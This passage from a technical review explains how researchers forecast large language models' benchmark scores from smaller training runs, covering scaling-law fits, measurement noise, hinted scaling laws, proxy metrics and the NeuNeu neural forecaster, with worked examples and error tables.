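On ARC-Easy, their fitted values are A = 1,533, α = 0.375, B = 2,923 and β = 0.381. They set chance accuracy at 29.2% instead of 25%, based on the average score of ten tiny models. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 137 billion training tokens, the two terms are 0.31 and 0.17, so Q is 0.62 and the predicted accuracy is 73%. A model half that size trained on twice as many tokens uses the same compute, but its predicted accuracy is only 71%. The fit used all the available runs, so this example doesn't show how well the formula predicts new ones.

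To test their compute formula, Krajewski and colleagues fitted it to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and predicted the scores of runs that used up to 6.7 times as much compute. The largest model had 17 billion parameters and was trained on about 350 billion tokens. The average error over 12 benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ to 5.6 on GSM8K.

They also compared the direct method with the two-step method. The average error was 1.5 points for the direct formula, 4.7 for a two-step version like the one above, and 4.4 for a two-step version that uses a straight line for the second step. They attribute the difference to errors that build up over the two steps. The comparison probably doesn't cover seven of the benchmarks, because the 1.5 points match the average for just five multiple-choice tests (ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, SciQ, PIQA and HellaSwag).

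A more flexible formula doesn't necessarily predict better. On the same tests, a direct formula with six constants fitted the small runs more closely than the simple two-constant formula, but its forecasts were off by 2.0 points.

The simple formula also assumes that unlimited compute would bring a perfect score, although some benchmarks contain faulty questions. When Krajewski and colleagues instead estimated the maximum score from the data, the error on HellaSwag fell from 3.0 points to 0.8. On WebQuestions, however, the estimated maximum was 51%, which they considered unlikely to be correct. The small models' scores were too far from the true maximum to estimate it reliably.

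### Do most scaling laws fail?

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) argue against relying on such forecasts. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) report in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* that the 2025 paper found only a minority of scaling laws for benchmark scores extrapolate reliably.

Later benchmark scores are hard to predict from small models partly because benchmarks don't all follow the same kind of curve. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) points out that some scores rise steadily with scale, while others level off or fall. A formula that only allows a score to rise can't predict a fall. Abilities that appear suddenly are also hard to predict, because small models' scores give no sign of the coming jump. Using loss to predict scores doesn't fully solve these problems, since models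 with nearly the same loss can differ considerably on benchmarks.

Krajewski and colleagues say their results challenge the view that benchmark scores are unpredictable, but they tested their formula under favourable conditions. All the models in the main experiments shared one training recipe and data mixture, and the largest extrapolation was less than tenfold. They also generally fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least five points above chance, because lower scores were noisier.

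They acknowledge that forecasts become reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs between benchmarks. The results also depended on the training data. When they trained models on C4, a corpus of general web text, the formula still fitted eight benchmarks well, but scores on code and mathematics were no better than guessing. Their results show that some benchmark scores are predictable under known conditions, which is compatible with most scaling laws failing elsewhere.

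Even a reliable scaling law may not be worth the extra training runs for a developer choosing data. In DataDecide, scaling-law forecasts led to no better decisions than ranking the datasets using models of one small size.

### Noise makes forecasts hard to check

Noise in the small models' scores can distort the curve fitted to them, and noise in the large model's score makes it hard to tell whether the forecast was right. Heineman and colleagues studied both problems by using small models to forecast OLMo 2 13B's scores.

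They measured each task's noise, again relative to its average score, over the last 30 checkpoints of the 13-billion-parameter run. Across 30 tasks, this noise correlated with the forecast error at 0.653, so forecasts tended to be worse on noisier tasks. A straight-line fit to the noise accounts for 43% of the variation in the error. If the tasks are independent, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.4 to 0.8. Part of the correlation may arise because the noise and the error are both relative to the score, which makes both look large on tasks where the model scores low.

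Heineman and colleagues suggest that noise in the large model's score limits how small the true forecast error can be. If a large model's expected score is 60% and its measured score has a standard deviation of one point, a forecast of exactly 60% will still miss the measured score by 0.8 points on average. A worse forecast of 61% will look more accurate whenever the measured score is above 60.5%, which happens about 31% of the time.

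If a forecast's error is smaller than the noise in the benchmark score, the close match may be luck. Some tasks, such as TriviaQA and MBPP+ (a programming test), had similar forecast errors of 2% to 3% but different amounts of noise, so the error is more informative on the less noisy task.

Averaging the large model's last few checkpoints gives a steadier score to compare with the forecast, but it doesn't remove variation between seeds. Few developers will repeat a large run to measure that variation. If the deviation between seeds on HumanEval is near the 1.75 points that Madaan and colleagues found, a single large run can't show whether a forecast is accurate to within one point. A convincing test therefore requires many benchmarks or several large models.

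Averaging checkpoints can also make the forecast more accurate. When Heineman and colleagues forecast bits per byte, averaging the small models' scores over their final checkpoints reduced the error on 20 of the 30 tasks. The error fell from 7.5% to 3.9% on GSM8K but rose from 7.7% to 8.9% on HumanEval.

The choice of metric made a larger difference. This table compares forecasts of each benchmark's usual score with forecasts of bits per byte. The errors are percentages of the large model's actual result, so an error of 10% on a score of 50% is five percentage points.

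| Benchmark | Error, usual score (%) | Error, bits per byte (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 38.6 | 5.9 |
| MBPP | 23.6 | 1.0 |
| Minerva MATH | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 9.7 | 2.1 |
| MMLU | 4.3 | 0.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| SQuAD | 7.6 | 27.8 |
| Jeopardy | 3.5 | 18.6 |

Bits per byte was easier to forecast on 73% of the benchmarks, but SQuAD and Jeopardy were clear exceptions. Forecasting it requires only the first of the two steps. A developer who wants to forecast accuracy must also convert bits per byte into accuracy, which is the difficult second step, so the lower errors don't mean that GSM8K accuracy can be forecast to within 6%.

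### Giving weak models hints

If every small model scores close to zero, many different curves fit their scores equally well. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by giving the models varying amounts of help, which makes the benchmark easier. It measures how accuracy depends on both help and compute, then uses that relationship to predict what a larger model would score with no help.

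The three kinds of hint tested include a worked solution that leaves out the final answer so that the model can't copy it. For the problem "A shop has 12 boxes of 8 pencils and 5 loose pencils. How many pencils does it have?", the hint might read "The boxes hold 12 × 8 = 96 pencils. Add the 5 loose ones."

- **Truncation:** the prompt includes the first part of the solution. If it includes the first sentence, the model only has to add 5 to 96.
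- **Masking:** the prompt includes the whole solution, but placeholders hide some of the words at random.
- **Logit mixing:** a stronger model, called the teacher, influences each token that the weak model writes.

Logits are the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. Logit mixing adds the two models' scores together:

mixed score = weak model's score + H × teacher's score

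H is the hint level, and at zero the weak model works alone. Suppose the weak model gives "86" a score of 2 and the correct number, "96", a score of 1, so its probability of writing "96" is 27%. The teacher scores them 0 and 4. With H = 0.5, adding half the teacher's scores to the weak model's gives 2 and 3, which raises the probability of "96" to 73%.

For all three kinds of hint, accuracy rose smoothly as the hint level increased, and larger models generally stayed ahead of smaller ones. More help had much the same effect as more compute, so van Adrichem and colleagues fitted a single formula to both:

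accuracy = max(F, L + (U − L) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is the base-10 logarithm of compute, so it rises by 1 each time compute increases tenfold. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. L and U are the lower and upper ends of the curve, and F is a minimum score for models too weak to be on its rising part. The three β values set the effect of compute, the effect of hints and the starting point.

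A simplified example, with F = L = 0, U = 1 and σ(2C + 4H − 47), shows why hints help. It gives these accuracies:

| Compute (FLOPs) | No hint | H = 0.5 | H = 1 | H = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 0.01% | 0.09% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| 10²⁰ | 0.09% | 0.7% | 4.7% | 26.9% |
| 10²³ | 26.9% | 73.1% | 95.3% | 99.3% |

Without hints, a test of a few hundred questions can't distinguish the two small models. At H = 1.5, they score 4.7% and 26.9%, a difference that is easy to measure. These scores correspond to inputs to σ of −3 and −1, so ten times as much compute adds 2 to the input. Comparing the hint levels shows that raising H by half a unit also adds 2.

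A developer can then forecast the large model's score from the small models' scores. At 10²⁰ FLOPs and H = 1, the value inside σ is −3. Removing the hint subtracts 4, and increasing compute a thousandfold adds 6. The result is −1, and σ(−1) gives a forecast of 26.9% without hints.

The forecast assumes that a given amount of help is equivalent to the same amount of compute for every model, including models much larger than those tested. In the measured data, this was a good approximation for logit mixing but less so for masking, where the pattern changed among the weakest models.

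### A forecast over a thousandfold increase in compute

The main test used Delphi, a series of pretrained models that differ in scale but share a training recipe. The models have 447 million to 25 billion parameters and were trained at 12 levels of compute, from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs. On the first 256 GSM8K test problems, the largest model scored 25.9%, while all the models trained with less than 10²² FLOPs scored between 0.5% and 2%.

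The most accurate forecasts came from logit mixing. The teacher, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, was given the full solution in its prompt and asked to solve the problem another way. When fitted only to models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs, the hinted law forecast the largest model's score to within 3 points. A standard scaling law fitted to the same models' scores without hints was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when the fit included models of up to 10²² FLOPs.

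The standard law in this comparison is a simple S-shaped curve fitted to all the small models' scores, including those near zero. Krajewski and colleagues would have excluded such low scores. Under their five-point rule, no model below 10²² FLOPs would have qualified, so their method would have produced no forecast from the small models. Hints are most useful in this situation.

The two-step method didn't solve the problem either. On ten Delphi models with one seed each, it predicted near-zero accuracy at every scale and missed the largest model's score by 16 to 24 points, because its second step was also fitted only to near-zero accuracies. Held (2026), who released Delphi, had fitted this step to stronger models from other developers. That works only if someone has already trained a model at least as good as the one being forecast. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that even then, small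 errors in the predicted loss led to large errors in the predicted accuracy.

Using repeated seeds made the hinted forecasts more accurate. Van Adrichem and colleagues made nine forecasts, starting with only the smallest models and adding larger ones. The average error was 3.3 points when they averaged over the available seeds, usually three at each level of compute, but 10.2 points when they used only one seed. They had only one run at 10²³ FLOPs, so nobody knows how much its score of 25.9% would change with another seed. The accuracy is impressive for a thousandfold extrapolation, but all nine forecasts are for the same large run.

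Hints without a teacher worked less well on Delphi. Models below 10²² FLOPs scored at most 12% even when the prompt contained the whole solution except the answer. In extrapolations of more than tenfold, masking gave forecasts well below the true score, and truncation gave forecasts well above it. The average of the two was fairly accurate because their errors largely cancelled, which may not happen on another benchmark.

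Van Adrichem and colleagues also tried this average on finished models from the Qwen and Gemma families. Two small Qwen2.5 models scored close to zero on AIME, a mathematics competition. The standard law predicted almost 100% for the 32-billion-parameter version, which scored 12%. The hinted forecast was 3 points off. In 19 such comparisons, including those on Delphi, the hinted forecast was closer 17 times. The main comparison left out cases where every model already scored above zero, which give a standard law more usable data to fit.

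### What a useful hint requires

Giving a model hints on a test can improve a forecast of its later scores only if the hints reveal partial ability, such as being able to finish a solution but not start one. Van Adrichem and colleagues prove that a hint can't improve a forecast if the hinted score depends only on the unhinted score. For example, suppose a program gives each model the correct answer on 30% of the questions. Two models that score zero without help will both score 30%, even if one is much closer to solving the problems.

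All three methods need a correct worked solution to each problem, at least as van Adrichem and colleagues used them. For AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, they had stronger language models write the solutions. Getting solutions this way will be difficult for problems no existing model can solve. Logit mixing also needs a teacher that splits text into the same tokens as the models under test.

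Logit mixing can also help weaker models more than stronger ones, because the teacher's scores have more influence on a model whose own scores for different tokens are close together than on a confident model. As a result, some smaller Qwen2.5 models scored higher than larger ones at the same hint level. Rescaling the teacher's scores largely corrected the order and reduced the forecast error from 6.4 points to 4.8. However, van Adrichem and colleagues chose this correction after seeing the problem and tested it only on AIME.

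Hints can also reduce the number of attempts needed to compare models. Van Adrichem and colleagues took seven finished models that scored between 0.06% and 0.81% on AIME and tried to recover their true order. With one attempt per problem, truncation hints raised Kendall's τ by 0.33. Without hints, it took about five attempts per problem to match the true order as closely. On Humanity's Last Exam, the correct order was unclear because ranking models by average score barely agreed with ranking them by how many problems they solved at least once in 50 attempts (τ = 0.05).

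### Measuring how well a model follows an expert

Patel and colleagues also use worked solutions, but they measure how well each model predicts each token of an expert's solution rather than having it answer the question. The expert can be a person or a stronger model. A model that can't solve a problem may still assign a high probability to the expert's next step when given the earlier ones.

Suppose the next four tokens of a solution rank 1st, 3rd, 9th and 2nd among the model's predictions. The model's top-1 accuracy is 25%, because only one token was its first choice, and its top-5 accuracy is 75%. Patel and colleagues combined ten such measures with eight ways of weighting the tokens to get 80 proxy metrics.

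They tested these proxy metrics on pairs of the 25 DataDecide corpora. In each pair, the better corpus was the one whose one-billion-parameter models had the higher average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. The best metric, top-5 accuracy with more weight on common tokens, ordered more than 85% of pairs correctly using models with 4 million parameters, which need only about a hundred-thousandth of the large models' compute. Small models' benchmark scores ordered pairs about as accurately only with more than a tenth of the large models' compute, or roughly 10,000 times as much as the proxy metric needed.

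The 85% is probably somewhat too high, because Patel and colleagues picked the best of the 80 metrics after seeing the results. In a separate experiment on 18 finished reasoning models, they chose the best metric on some tasks and tested it on others. That metric had an average Spearman correlation of 0.54 with benchmark scores, compared with 0.36 for loss on web text. A learned combination of all 80 metrics reached 0.81.

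Proxy metrics can also help forecast scores within a single run. Patel and colleagues used checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B up to step 80,000 to fit curves that convert a predictor into benchmark accuracy, and checked the result at step 1.4 million. They compared three predictors, each on ten benchmarks:

| Predictor | Average error (points) | Error on MMLU (points) | Error on ARC-Easy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
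| Proxy metric | 2.4 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| Training steps completed | 5.5 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| Loss on web text | 5.9 | 3.6 | 0.1 |

The proxy metric had the lowest average error but was the best predictor on only five of the ten benchmarks. The test also starts at step 80,000, or roughly 340 billion tokens, which is later than most ablations end. A developer would also have to forecast the proxy metric before converting it into accuracy. In a separate test on harder benchmarks, Patel and colleagues extrapolated proxy metrics to about four times the compute, with an average error of 3% of each metric's range.

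### Learning from other models' training curves

Hu, Lourie, Cho and two colleagues later responded to unreliable scaling laws by training a neural network, NeuNeu, to predict how an accuracy curve will continue, rather than looking for a better formula. They trained it on 66 accuracy curves from each of 144 DataDecide runs, which covered six model sizes and 24 corpora.

NeuNeu forecasts later benchmark scores from the scores in the first part of a run, the amount of compute between them, and the probabilities that the latest checkpoint gives to 256,000 tokens of held-out text. It uses the individual probabilities because two models can have the same average loss but predict different parts of the text poorly. It outputs a range as well as a single prediction.

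Hu and colleagues tested NeuNeu on runs with a new seed, a new corpus or a different architecture, including Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. After the first 20% of each run, NeuNeu predicted the remaining scores with an average error of 1.99 points. A logistic scaling law, which converts loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve, had an error of 3.56 points, even though it used the true loss at each later checkpoint, which a developer would normally have to predict.

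But NeuNeu had an advantage too, because it used the run's own early scores and the logistic law did not. A version of NeuNeu with no information about loss achieved about 90% of the improvement, so most of the gain came from learning how accuracy curves develop. Early scores alone don't explain the gain, because LC-PFN, an existing network for predicting many kinds of learning curves, also used them and did only about as well as the logistic law.

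The average errors mostly reflect MMLU. The published figures match an average over 66 tasks, made up of MMLU's 57 subjects and nine other benchmarks. NeuNeu also predicted those nine benchmarks better than the logistic law did, with an average error of 1.8 points compared with 3.6. Its error was 0.5 points on HellaSwag but 5.3 on BoolQ.

NeuNeu's predicted ranges were close to accurate, with 77.6% of later scores falling within ranges that should have contained 80%. It also worked on 13 tasks it wasn't trained on, although these were probably similar to the rest, since most of the 66 tasks are MMLU subjects. Hu and colleagues tested only classification tasks, so it isn't clear how well the method would work on written solutions to mathematics or programming problems.

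Hu and colleagues also used the forecasts to predict which of two runs would finish with the higher score on a task. NeuNeu's predictions were right 76.6% of the time. The logistic law's were right 63.7% of the time, so even a perfect forecast of average loss would often have led to the wrong choice. These figures aren't comparable with DataDecide's 80% for pairs of corpora, because the runs appear to include models of very different sizes and most of the tasks are single MMLU subjects.
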